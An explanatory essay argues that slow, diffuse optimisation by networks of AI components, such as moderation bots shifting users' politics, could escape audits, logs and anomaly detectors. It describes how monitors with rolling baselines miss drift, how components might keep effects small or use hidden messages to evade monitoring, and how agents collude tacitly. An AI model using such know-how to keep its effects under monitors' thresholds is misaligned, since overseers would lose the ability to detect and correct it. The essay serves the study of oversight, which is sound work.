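# Why diffuse, slowly accumulating optimisation by networked AI could escape human monitoring

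## The argument and the kinds of monitoring it concerns

Companies increasingly run AI systems in networks, where many programs with narrow jobs act on the same users, markets or machines. *Diffuse optimisation* occurs when many such programs together steer towards an outcome, each contributing a small part. One argument in AI safety is that networked AI could steer the world in this way so slowly that audits, logs and automatic alarms would never flag it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical group of moderation bots on a large social networking site. Some are meant to raise user engagement and others to filter out unwanted content. None has instructions about politics, but together they subtly and systematically shift users' political views.

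Anyone who inspected one of these bots would find it doing its job. The engagement bots' records would show rising engagement, and the filters' records would list removed posts. Neither would show the change that matters, a shift in the users' average political opinion. The case is hypothetical, and Hammond and colleagues call discussion of such phenomena among advanced AI agents "necessarily quite speculative".

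### Terms

A *component* is a single AI model, agent or program in a network, of the kind that developers usually test and log on its own. Many components are agents, a word that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses only for systems that repeatedly plan a step, act and observe the result. A component can also be simpler, such as a fixed filter that deletes posts containing certain words.

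*Optimisation* is any process that pushes the world towards a narrow range of outcomes and keeps pushing after a disturbance. A thermostat does this with room temperature, without wanting anything. Similarly, Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing a goal to a system only when doing so helps to predict what the system will do. In their example, the goal of building a mound predicts a great deal about a termite colony but little about a single termite. An *emergent goal* is an outcome that helps to predict what a group does even though no member aims for it.

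A *locus* is a single place, such as one model or one controller, where a goal is represented or decided on. If the owner of the social network had ordered the bots to favour one party, that order would be a locus, and an investigator could look for it. The case as Hammond and colleagues describe it has no locus.

An *aggregate variable* is a quantity that describes the whole system rather than any one component, such as average opinion on a site or the average price in a market. To tell whether a variable has moved, a monitor needs a *baseline*, a record of normal behaviour, and a *threshold*, the size of deviation at which the monitor raises an alarm or a rule requires a report. Much of the argument depends on the difference between two kinds of baseline. A fixed baseline stays the same, such as users' opinions in the month before the bots started, while a rolling baseline moves forward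 with time, such as an average over the last thirty days. *Drift* is a slow change in one direction, in which each step is small compared with ordinary variation. Drift keeps looking small against a rolling baseline, however far the variable has moved, because the baseline moves with it.

### What an audit, a log and an anomaly detector examine

An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against a claim or standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines audits of the leading AI companies as third-party verification of their safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices, based on access to non-public information. Besides individual models, auditors would examine how a company uses AI internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety. An audit this broad could still cover a whole company without examining anything outside it.

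*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats the frequency of audits as one of four things a company has to decide, along with their scope, who carries them out and what sensitive information the auditors may see. Auditors see nothing between visits unless somebody keeps records for them. Some standard documentation has the same limit. A model card, the usual summary of how a developer built a model and how well it performs, describes a trained system frozen before deployment, as Hammond and colleagues note.

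Logs keep a running record of events between audits, such as a bot removing a post, with the time and the input it acted on. A log can cover every moment that a component runs, and it goes back as far as the operator chooses to store it. But a person or a program has to read it with a question in mind, and that question is often about an incident somebody has already noticed.

It also matters who holds the log. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected practitioners' views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, they list fragmented logging among the barriers. When the parts of a system run in separate places, operators struggle to combine the records, and communication delays prevent anyone from capturing the state of every agent at the same instant.

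An anomaly detector is a program that reads such records automatically. It measures something about a component, such as how many posts a bot removes in an hour. It builds a profile of that measure from a period of normal running, and this profile serves as the baseline. It then computes how far recent behaviour is from the baseline and raises an alarm if the distance passes the threshold.

Slides from SRI, a research institute, describe an early example called NIDES, which looked for intruders and misuse on computer systems. NIDES compared a short-term profile of each user's recent behaviour with a historical one. It updated the historical profile every day and gradually gave older data less weight. This was sensible because people change their habits for innocent reasons, and a detector that never adjusted would keep raising false alarms. But it also means that the baseline shifts with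 the user's behaviour. SRI listed slow movement to a new norm as one known difficulty of the statistical approach and suggested tests for trends as a possible remedy.

Practice with AI systems is less settled than this description suggests. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report asked whether anyone had established baselines and how often monitoring should happen. One asked how monitoring differs from an audit. To keep the subject manageable, Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" to mean only measuring an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes indicators of society at large and broad economic trends. One of their six categories does cover large-scale impacts, but they found that the field still lacks agreed measures for these, and that reports of single incidents may miss a harm that is spread over thousands of people and may not be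 visible in any one of them.

### The five premises

With these terms the argument can be put in five premises.

1. A network of components can pursue an outcome that no component holds as a goal.
2. The network's effect can build up from steps that are each smaller than ordinary variation.
3. Monitors test components, over short periods, against thresholds.
4. Nobody measures the aggregate variable against a fixed baseline.
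5. By the time the effect is plain, correcting it is costly.

The conclusion is that a network could cause a large, unwanted change without any monitor raising an alarm while the change is still easy to correct. The argument does not establish how often this would happen, and it requires all five premises to hold of the same system at once.

Under premise 1, no single component contains the unwanted goal. If the premise is false, some component does contain it, and a sufficiently thorough inspection of components will find it. The word "pursue" in this premise can be read strongly or weakly. On the strong reading, the network optimises in the full sense, so if a news event pushed users' opinions back, the bots would shift them again. On the weak reading, the bots have side effects that happen to push opinions in the same direction, and nothing would restore the shift if something else reversed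 it.

Hammond and colleagues make a related distinction between emergent behaviour, which the whole exhibits and no part does, and mere accumulation. The political shift could arise either way. Suppose angry posts hold attention and one party's supporters write more of them. Each engagement bot would then tilt slightly towards that party, and the tilts would add up. Or suppose the filters remove posts of a certain style, the people who write that way leave, and the engagement bots then learn from the users who stay. A bot tested alone might then show no tilt. A monitor could miss the shift in both cases, but each case would need different tests to find it.

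The second premise is that daily changes too small to notice can add up to a large one over time. As an invented example, suppose the average position of users on a 100-point political scale varies by a point from day to day for ordinary reasons, and the bots add a hundredth of a point daily. No single day's reading would look odd, but after three years the bots would have moved the average by about 11 points. A good statistical test might catch the drift much earlier, depending on what data it compares.

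Premises 3 and 4 describe what people and institutions do, so they could make either premise false by deciding to act differently. The two premises are also distinct, because a company could test its bots continuously for ten years without ever looking at average opinion, and a polling firm could publish average opinion every month without knowing anything about the bots.

The argument depends more on premise 4 than on any of the other four. Even if the first three premises were all true, a single long series of measurements of the right variable, with a fixed starting point, would reveal the shift. It would not reveal the cause, since opinions also move with elections and the price of food. Someone would also have had to choose the variable beforehand, which is difficult because a social network has an enormous number of aggregate variables and nothing in the bots' instructions singles out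 politics. The word "nobody" in the premise is stronger than necessary. It is enough that nobody who could act on the measurement makes it or receives it.

Premise 5 is needed to show that discovering the shift late would be harmful. If opinions returned to where they were within a month of the site switching off the bots, missing the shift would do little harm. The argument therefore depends on the shift being hard to reverse. People may keep their new views, or advertisers and political parties may have built their plans around the site as it now is.

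### Three versions of the argument

People who discuss this risk often have different stories in mind, and the stories call for different defences.

The mildest form is unintended drift, as in the story about angry posts. The components have side effects that point in the same direction and accumulate. Nothing in the network responds to the monitor, and the components may hardly respond to one another.

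In tacit coordination, the components also adapt to each other and settle into behaviour that suits them jointly, without any agreement or message between them. The best-known form is *tacit collusion*, in which sellers or traders keep prices favourable to them all without communicating. On the social network, an engagement bot and a filter might each score better when the other favours the same kind of user, so both come to favour that kind. Reid and colleagues use words such as "collude" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying intent or understanding, and the argument requires neither.

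In the version with deliberate concealment, a component keeps its effects small because a monitor is watching, or a person who controls several components keeps their effects small for the same reason. The failures that Reid and colleagues examine include agents that evade monitoring through hidden messages. Rao and colleagues describe workshops in which participants raised the possibility of a model that tries to subvert its own monitoring.

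The argument needs only drift and tacit coordination. Concealment adds an adversary, which may adjust to a longer record or an extra measurement, whereas steps that are small by accident do not shrink in response to either. But concealment also gives up part of premise 1, because something has to represent the monitor and the aim of avoiding it, and inspectors can look for that locus.

One case falls between the versions. If operators remove every component that sets off an alarm, the components that remain will tend to be those whose effects are small or slow. This selection produces much the same result as concealment, but no component is concealing anything, so the case belongs with drift.

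### Who has put the argument forward

Parts of the argument are about twenty years old. Jeffrey Mogul wrote in 2006 about emergent failures in systems made of many interacting parts. In 2019 Eric Drexler described a future in which AI consists of many specialised services, and David Manheim catalogued failures that occur only when several systems interact. In 2020 Andrew Critch and David Krueger argued that aligning each AI system with its own user is not enough. Critch later wrote about "agent-agnostic" processes, which continue no matter which agents take part. Paul Christiano (2019), Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) and Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) have written about the concern behind premise 5, that humans could gradually lose control.

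Hammond and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. Besides discussing the moderation bots, they observe that developers test AI systems in isolation, and that minor harms, each tolerable alone, could compound in a way that inspecting a single agent would not make obvious. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published their work, has since invited research proposals, in *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, on when unexpected goals might emerge from several AI agents, and how quickly.

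Later authors have mostly restated premise 1 for their own fields. *Looking Forward* (2025), on the reliability of AI agents, warns that a system can produce bad outcomes even when each agent in it behaves as intended, and recommends monitoring agents collectively as well as individually. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes simple AI systems that inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals distinct from those of any member, an idea it credits to Drexler and to Hammond and colleagues. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, add that some failures arise between agents that belong to different owners, where no single owner's controls reach. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes a more modest engineering claim, that a large network of agents can still deadlock, with agents stuck waiting for one another, after engineers have shown each agent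 to be safe by itself.

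## How a network can pursue an outcome that no component aims at

Whether premise 1 is true depends on what counts as pursuing an outcome. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests, and three of them suit networks because an observer can apply them without finding an explicit goal in the system.

### Three tests for a goal

Dennett's test is whether ascribing a goal to a system helps to predict it, an approach he called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, can anticipate many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) interprets this to mean, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system has goals. An observer can only find that describing it in terms of goals fits well or badly.

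*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a way to measure Dennett's idea. The method takes a utility function, which scores each possible outcome, and works out how a system trying to raise that score would behave. The better this hypothesis predicts the system's actual choices, the more goal-directed the system is towards that score. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, explain the measure with a mouse in a maze. The measure is lowest if the mouse moves at random and highest if the mouse always makes the uniquely best move towards the cheese.

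Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such measure is objective. One of their reasons is that a mouse could take the same path through the maze whether it wants this piece of cheese, wants any cheese or wants to stop being hungry. Similarly, a steady shift of opinion towards one party could mean that the moderation bots aim to help that party. If that party's supporters happen to write more angry posts, the shift fits the goal of showing people angry posts equally well. An observer could tell the two goals apart only if something changed, for instance if the other party's supporters became the angrier ones. Once agents respond to one another, calculating the measure also takes exponentially more work as the number of possible decisions grows, so nobody could do the full calculation for thousands of interacting bots.

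Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If somebody overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. A satellite in orbit is not an optimising system, because it doesn't tend to return to its old orbit after a nudge.

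Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimising system, because it recovers from a push but not from a wall across its path. With a robot that lifts the ball over walls, the system can recover from many more disturbances. Flint's definition does not require any part of the system to be in charge. A tree regrows after somebody cuts off a branch, and Flint argues that it makes no sense to ask which part of the tree does the optimising. If he is right, optimisation that is not located in any one part is common in nature.

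In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues point out that Flint leaves open which part of such a system is the agent and which is its environment. Under their own causal test, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

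The causal test can give different answers for the same device, depending on whether the process that created it is included. If somebody replaced a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat would keep turning the cooler on in cold weather, so the thermostat alone fails the test. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process pass together. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished program, which no longer learns. A moderation bot might therefore fail on its own but pass together with the company that retrains it every week.

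### A goal that neither of two parts has

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* proves a version of premise 1 for a very small system, an actor-critic learner that makes a single decision. Actor-critic learning is a common design in reinforcement learning. Engineers train the critic only to predict accurately how much reward each possible action will bring, and they train the actor only to choose actions the critic rates highly. Neither part directly maximises reward, but the system as a whole learns to get it. The paper shows that an observer can model the two parts as one agent whose goal is the reward, and that this simpler model still gives the right predictions after somebody intervenes on the system.

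The proof shows that premise 1 is coherent, but it is weaker evidence that such goals arise by accident, because engineers chose the reward and built the two parts to work together.

The same work also shows that a group cannot be an agent, except in a trivial sense, if none of its components adapts its way of acting when the rest of the system starts to work differently. (In the trivial sense, anything counts as an agent if every outcome satisfies its goal equally.) The result holds under stated conditions, chiefly that the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends. By this result, a network made only of fixed filters could have large side effects but no goal of its own. For the network to have a goal, at least some of the components, or the people who update them, have to respond to what happens.

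### How small contributions come to point the same way

Nobody designed the moderation bots to work together on politics, so premise 1 also requires some other way for their contributions to push in the same direction. Four mechanisms could make this happen without a plan.

The simplest way this happens is through a shared proxy. A social media company wants satisfied users but cannot measure satisfaction directly, so it scores every engagement bot on a substitute, such as clicks. Each bot learns which posts raise clicks. If angry posts get more clicks, each bot promotes a little more anger, and the bots need no contact with one another because they are all scored the same way. An auditor who read their code would find the instruction to raise clicks but nothing linking clicks to anger, because that link is a fact about the users. The drift towards anger would stop if angry posts no longer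 got more clicks.

Selection requires even less of the components, because they do not have to learn. The operator runs several variants of a bot, measures how each performs, gives more traffic to the better ones and repeats. Any trait that goes along with a good score spreads, whether or not anybody has noticed it. Suppose, for example, that half the bots tilt slightly towards one party, that these bots score 2 per cent higher, and that the company reallocates traffic every week in proportion to score. The tilted bots' share of traffic would rise from 50 to about 50.5 per cent in the first week, which nobody would remark on, and to about 74 per cent after a year. Gharbawi's *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, similarly describes distributed AI in which useful behaviours spread and obsolete ones fade as operators replace individual agents. It adds that such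 incremental development would make early detection difficult.

In stigmergy, components coordinate through marks they leave in a shared environment. An ant that finds food lays a scent trail on its way home. Other ants follow the trail and add to it, while the scent on unused trails evaporates, so the colony converges on good routes even though no ant compares them. In the classic account of termite building, a termite drops a pellet of soil, the pellet prompts other termites to drop theirs nearby, and a pillar grows. Machines can do this too. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2014 demonstration by Justin Werfel and others in which simple robots modelled on termites built large structures with no central coordination.

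Bots on a social network can influence each other through shared marks such as like counts. One bot promotes a post, the post collects likes, and a second bot treats the likes as evidence of quality and promotes the post further. An investigator who searched the logs for messages between the bots would find none. The evidence would be in the like counts, which both bots can read and users also change.

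The last mechanism is a common origin. Many components may run on the same underlying model, so a small bias in that model appears in all of them. Suppose that each of 1,000 bots has a political tilt of about one unit. If the tilts are independent and equally likely to go either way, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 32 units, the square root of 1,000. If all the bots share one bias, the total is 1,000 units. With a correlation of only 0.1 between the bots' tilts, the typical total is about 318 units, ten times the independent figure. The
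 general formula for *n* bots with a correlation of *r* is the square root of *n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Hammond and colleagues raise a related worry about markets, where traders who act on the same signals can all buy or sell at once. They think the problem could grow considerably if a few leading models made the decisions for a vast number of seemingly diverse agents.

With a shared bias, the components' pushes simply add up, and nothing responds to the result. Selection and marks both respond to it, because the operator keeps measuring and reallocating, and each new mark changes what the components do next. They are therefore better candidates for pursuit in the strong sense, in which the network restores an outcome after a disturbance. As of February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents such as those built on language models.

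### Processes that outlast their participants

Andrew Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes processes that reach the same outcome even if someone replaces any one participant. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is also "agent-agnostic", because the group still arrives even though different people lead at different moments. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who contributed to the concept, explains the term through roles. In a market, for example, the relations between producers and consumers may explain an outcome better than any particular firm's decisions.

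Critch illustrates this mainly with fictional stories about a "production web" of automated companies. In one version, the companies automate their managers first. In another they begin with their engineers, and in a third the banks automate as well instead of being bypassed. Humans lose control of the economy in every version because companies that automate less fall behind. Critch calls this competitive pressure a control loop because it keeps the process on course by removing whatever slows production, regardless of who is slow. He thinks treating the process as an agent would cause more confusion than it is worth.

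If the moderation bots formed a process of this kind, repairing one of them would achieve little. If the operator removed the most tilted bot, the weekly reallocation of traffic would favour the next most tilted one. Critch uses the walkers to make the general point that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave it. For the bots, the equivalent would be changing the score the company uses to select them.

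The stories explain why companies would automate, but they explain less well why the result would be harmful. A company whose software served its owners could automate just as fully, trade just as fast and spend the profits as the owners wished. Something else has to go wrong, such as the company harming outsiders or its owners losing the ability to tell whether the software serves them. In Critch's stories, something else does go wrong, because the companies' true objectives come from training and are opaque. But then some of the harm comes from flawed goals inside the components, where a good enough inspection might find them.

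### Groups with a decision procedure

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit analyse more familiar groups, such as companies, courts and committees, which decide by explicit procedures. They argue that a group like this can hold views that its members do not. Suppose a committee of three removes a post only if it is both false and harmful. Ann thinks the post is both, Ben thinks it is false but harmless, and Cara thinks it is harmful but true. If the committee votes on each ground separately, a majority finds the post false and a majority finds it harmful. The committee then applies its rule and removes the post, although two of its three members would have kept it.

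A committee of this kind satisfies the wording of premise 1, but it would not escape a monitor for long, because an auditor can read the recorded rule and votes and work out what the committee will do. The committee's decision procedure is a locus even though no member is, whereas the moderation bots have no such procedure.

How a group combines its members' actions also affects whether it behaves like an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* reports a simulation of five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent, and compared the results with a baseline that always predicted the old levels. When the middle preference won the vote, the single-agent model had 88.6 per cent less error than the baseline.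 Under a scheme that charges voters for the effect of their votes on others, it had 95 per cent less. When a citizen drawn at random decided for the whole country, the model did 9.3 per cent worse than the baseline. The simulation is a simplified proof of concept, and the last figure partly reflects the difficulty of fitting a model to random decisions. Still, it suggests that knowing the members well is not enough to tell whether their group will act like an agent.

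### Four cases

The tests disagree about ordinary examples, and the disagreements help to place the moderation bots.

Hammond and colleagues say that a termite colony passes the prediction test. It also passes the disturbance test, since termites repair a damaged mound. It passes the causal test only when considered together with the natural selection that shaped its habits. If dropping soil somehow made holes larger, termites would probably keep dropping it, for the same reason that the thermostat keeps switching on the cooler.

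A market can be described as seeking the price at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. Someone who assumes this can predict what a bad harvest will do to the price of bread. The price also tends to return to this level after a disturbance, because a price that is too high leaves sellers with unsold goods. But if a government promised to buy whatever was left over, sellers would go on producing a surplus, because they respond to profit rather than to the balance of supply and demand. The market therefore fails the causal test for balance, although each seller passes it for its own profit.

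A river flowing to the sea is a larger version of Flint's ball in a valley. If something blocks the river, the water rises until it can flow round, so the river weakly passes the disturbance test. It fails the other two tests. Assuming that the river wants to reach the sea adds nothing to knowing that water runs downhill, and it gives the wrong answer for rivers that end in an inland lake. The water would also still run downhill if reaching the sea came to have quite different effects.

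The result for the moderation bots depends on what they have learned. In one version, they show angry posts because anger gets clicks within the hour, and the posts happen to change some users' politics. If the posts stopped doing so, the bots would still show them, so the network fails the causal test for political opinion, much as the market fails it for balance. In another version, the company scores the bots on whether users are still active months later, committed partisans turn out to stay longest, and the bots learn to show whatever makes people partisan. If those posts stopped having that effect, the bots would switch to others, so this network passes the test.

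Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a single recommender system. Other researchers had proposed making such a system safe by rewarding it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers commonly build the user model from past click data, and that the system's behaviour then still depends on how its recommendations change people. They interpret this as the system influencing people in a goal-directed way.

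| Case and outcome | Does a goal predict it? | Does it return after a disturbance? | Would it adapt if its effect changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termite colony building a mound | Yes | Yes | Only together with natural selection |
| Market price balancing supply and demand | Yes | Yes | No, though each seller adapts for profit |
| River reaching the sea | No | Weakly | No |
| Bots that show angry posts for quick clicks | Only while one party is angrier | No | No |
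| Bots that learn to make users partisan | Yes | Probably | Yes, if they keep learning |

### Is it only a side effect?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that premise 1 describes a side effect as if it were a goal. A factory reliably produces smoke but does not pursue it. On this view, the bots pursue engagement, the change in politics is a side effect, and saying that the network has its own aim suggests a hidden will that does not exist. Critch's refusal to call his processes agents gives the objection some support. So does the problem that Rajcic and Søgaard raise, since anyone looking back at a shift in opinion can find some goal that fits it.

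Defenders can answer that a side effect and a pursued outcome respond to a disturbance in observably different ways. Let *x* be the average political opinion on the site today. If the bots push by a constant amount *d* each day, tomorrow's value is *x* + *d*. If they steer towards a level *m* and close a fraction *k* of the gap each day, tomorrow's value is *x* + *k*(*m* − *x*). Suppose a news event moves opinion five points away from where the bots were taking it. Under the constant push, opinion permanently stays five points behind the path it would have followed. If the bots steer with *k* = 0.01, this difference halves in 69 days and nearly disappears within a year.

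This answer turns the dispute into one about evidence, but compensation alone does not settle it, since the river compensates too. Opinions might also return to their old level without any help from the bots, because people still talk to the same friends and family. An investigator would need a comparison group of users for whom the company had switched the bots off or stopped updating them. As in the causal test, it would also help to know whether the bots change their behaviour when their influence on users changes.

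The objection seems right about networks whose components only share a bias or optimise for immediate clicks. It is much less convincing when operators keep selecting or retraining components on long-run results that depend on users' opinions, because this process can bring back a shift in those opinions after someone has reversed it.

Even if the objection is right about a particular network, the harm can still accumulate, because small daily pushes add up whether or not they count as pursuing a goal. But the network will not resist correction. If the bots contribute equally and their pushes simply add together, removing a tenth of the bots removes about a tenth of the total push, and changing the score they all depend on can stop it altogether. Users may keep the opinions they have already formed, but the bots will not counteract efforts to inform those users better.

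If an operator repairs one component of a network that compensates, other components may take over what it was doing, so that the effect of the repair fades. The operator would have to keep measuring opinion for months to find out whether the repair had worked. The network may also look harmless once it has reached its target, because it then holds opinion steady, and a monitor with a rolling baseline would record the new level as normal.

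## What tests of single components cannot reveal

If an auditor compares each moderation bot's behaviour separately with the posts that users see and finds no relationship, the bots might still jointly determine what users see. Several components together can carry information about an outcome that none of them carries alone, which information theorists call *synergy*.

### The exclusive-or example

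*Mutual information* measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about an outcome *Y*, and H(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty left after someone learns *X*, then the mutual information is

I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*).

It is zero if the two quantities are independent.

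Suppose an engagement bot and a filter each have two settings, 0 and 1, and each picks its setting daily by a separate fair coin toss. Users see partisan posts when the settings differ and neutral posts when they match, a rule logicians call "exclusive or".

| Engagement bot | Filter | Posts that users see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Neutral |
| 0 | 1 | Partisan |
| 1 | 0 | Partisan |
| 1 | 1 | Neutral |

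If an auditor knows only that the engagement bot is set to 1, partisan and neutral posts are still equally likely, because the filter could be at either setting. The auditor's uncertainty remains one bit, so the engagement bot's setting alone provides 0 bits of information about the posts. The same is true of the filter's setting. An auditor who knows both settings can predict the outcome with certainty, so together they provide 1 bit.

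Testing one bot for longer would not help, because even ten years of its settings would give no information about the posts. An ordinary A/B test would also fail, because users with the engagement bot fixed at 0 and users with it fixed at 1 would both see partisan posts on half of all days. The auditor could find the effect by keeping the filter's setting fixed while changing the engagement bot's, or by recording both settings alongside the posts. The example therefore rules out tests that ignore the other components, but not tests of one component within the running network.

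Real components are also unlikely to be perfectly balanced. If the filter were at 1 on 60 per cent of days instead of half, the engagement bot's setting alone would carry about 0.03 bits of information about the posts, and a long enough record would reveal the connection. That information is exactly zero only when the balance is perfect, but networks close to that point would still be hard to diagnose one component at a time.

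The problem can get worse with more components. Suppose ten bots each toss a fair coin to choose a setting of 0 or 1, and users see partisan posts whenever an odd number of bots are set to 1. An auditor who knew nine of the ten settings would still have no better than even odds of guessing whether users see partisan posts.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

In most cases, each component reveals something and the combination reveals more. In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, Williams and Beer (2010) proposed partial information decomposition, which divides what two sources reveal about an outcome into four amounts. Two are the *unique* information that each source has and the other lacks. The third is *redundant* information, which is available from either source, as when both are copies of the outcome. The fourth is *synergistic* information, which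 is available only from the two together, as with exclusive or. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) give depth perception as an example of synergy, since neither eye alone encodes three-dimensional structure.

If *R* is the redundant amount, *U*₁ and *U*₂ the unique amounts and *S* the synergistic amount, then

I(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = *R* + *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *S*,
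I(*X*₁; *Y*) = *R* + *U*₁,
I(*X*₂; *Y*) = *R* + *U*₂.

An observer can estimate the three quantities on the left, but the right has four unknowns. Researchers have to define one of the four, usually redundancy, before they can calculate the rest, and they have proposed several incompatible definitions.

The choice of definition affects the measured synergy even in simple cases. Suppose users see a post only if the engagement bot promotes it and the filter lets it through, and each does so half the time, independently. The two decisions together carry 0.81 bits about whether users see the post, and each alone carries 0.31. A common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) analyses the same logical rule but counts as synergy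 only what someone could disclose without revealing anything about either decision alone, which gives 0.31 bits. Two auditors could agree on the data and still disagree about the amount of synergy. Under either definition, though, a test of one bot would reveal part of the effect.

### A criterion for larger systems

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) extended this approach to systems that change over time. In one example, a system redraws a row of random bits at every step, usually preserving their parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even). If it preserves parity 90 per cent of the time, the parity at one step carries about 0.53 bits of information about the parity at the next. No single bit carries any information about the next step's parity or about any of its bits.

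To look for such patterns in larger systems, Rosas and colleagues proposed a practical criterion. Let *V* be an aggregate variable that an observer can calculate from the components' states, and let *X*ⱼ be the state of component *j*. The score is the aggregate variable's information about its own next value, minus the sum of what each component carries about that value:

Ψ = I(*V* now; *V* next) − Σⱼ I(*X*ⱼ now; *V* next).

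In the parity example the sum is zero, so Ψ is 0.53. A positive score is enough to establish emergence as Rosas and colleagues define it. The information that the components provide separately cannot exceed the sum of their individual amounts, so any surplus must come from their combination.

This reasoning works only if the components' states determine the aggregate variable, apart from noise. If the bots are the only components, users' average opinion does not meet this condition, because opinions persist from one day to the next whatever the bots do. The score could then be positive without any synergy between the bots. An auditor would have to count the users as components too, or choose a variable that the bots determine, such as the share of partisan posts on the site.

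Emergence can be present even when the score is negative, because the sum counts redundant information once for every component that holds it. Suppose ten components all hold the same unchanging bit, and each also holds a random bit of its own. The parity of the random bits stays the same from step to step. An aggregate variable made up of the shared bit and the parity carries 2 bits about its own next value. Each component carries 1 bit about that value, the shared one, so the sum is 10 bits and Ψ is 2 − 10 = −8, even though the parity provides 1 bit of synergy.

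Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, found this problem in real data. They scored six recordings of ten Japanese sweetfish swimming in a tank, with the centre of the school as the aggregate variable. The fish visibly moved as a group, but the average score was −0.01. A simulated flock that circled rigidly scored −1.39. Sas and colleagues then added back the surplus copies of the information that all ten animals shared, and the scores rose to 0.98 and 0.66. (In the invented example above, this correction adds back nine surplus bits and gives the right answer, 1.)

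The correction may add back too much. Sas and colleagues took the redundancy to be the smallest amount of information that any one animal carried, which is the most that all of them could have in common. A positive corrected score is therefore weaker evidence than a positive original one.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these measures to groups of ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not see each other's guesses or know the size of the group. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

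The game is hard for agents that all reason alike. Suppose the target is 204. If all ten agents guess 20, the total is 200, which is too low, and if they all move to 21, the total is 210, which is too high. They could alternate indefinitely. They could succeed if six stayed at 20 and four moved to 21, but they cannot exchange messages to arrange this.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the Plain condition, agents received only the game's instructions. In the Persona condition, each agent also received an invented identity with a name, occupation and personality. The ToM ("theory of mind") condition combined personas with an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement those guesses.

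The aggregate variable was the group's error, the difference between its total and the target. To test whether a score could be due to chance, Riedl compared it with scores from shuffled versions of the same record. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which leaves the group's total unchanged but destroys any lasting role, such as one agent always guessing low. The other rearranges the record in time, which disrupts how the agents' guesses follow one another from round to round.

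On the practical criterion, only about 3.5 per cent of groups scored significantly higher than their shuffled records, where chance alone would produce about 5 per cent at the usual significance level. Someone who watched a single group would therefore normally have found nothing. But when Riedl combined the results of all the groups, the evidence for synergy was very strong, and the typical score was slightly above zero in every condition after correction for bias. A separate test, which did not need an aggregate variable, measured synergy between pairs of agents. About 32 per cent of groups passed it, from 18 per cent in the ToM condition to 44 per cent in the Persona condition.

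These results depend on the baseline used for comparison. All the agents receive the same feedback, so they may look coordinated only because they react to the same signal. In one check on the pair test, Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that repeatedly halve the range without considering one another. Only the ToM groups still showed significant synergy. When Riedl instead removed a steady trend over time, the Plain and Persona groups showed significant synergy and the ToM groups did not, which Riedl attributes to having too little data for so fine a measure. Among other models, the combined test on the practical criterion was significant for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 but not for Gemini 2.0 Flash or the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that groups of language-model agents can show synergy, but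 much weaker evidence about which instructions produce it.

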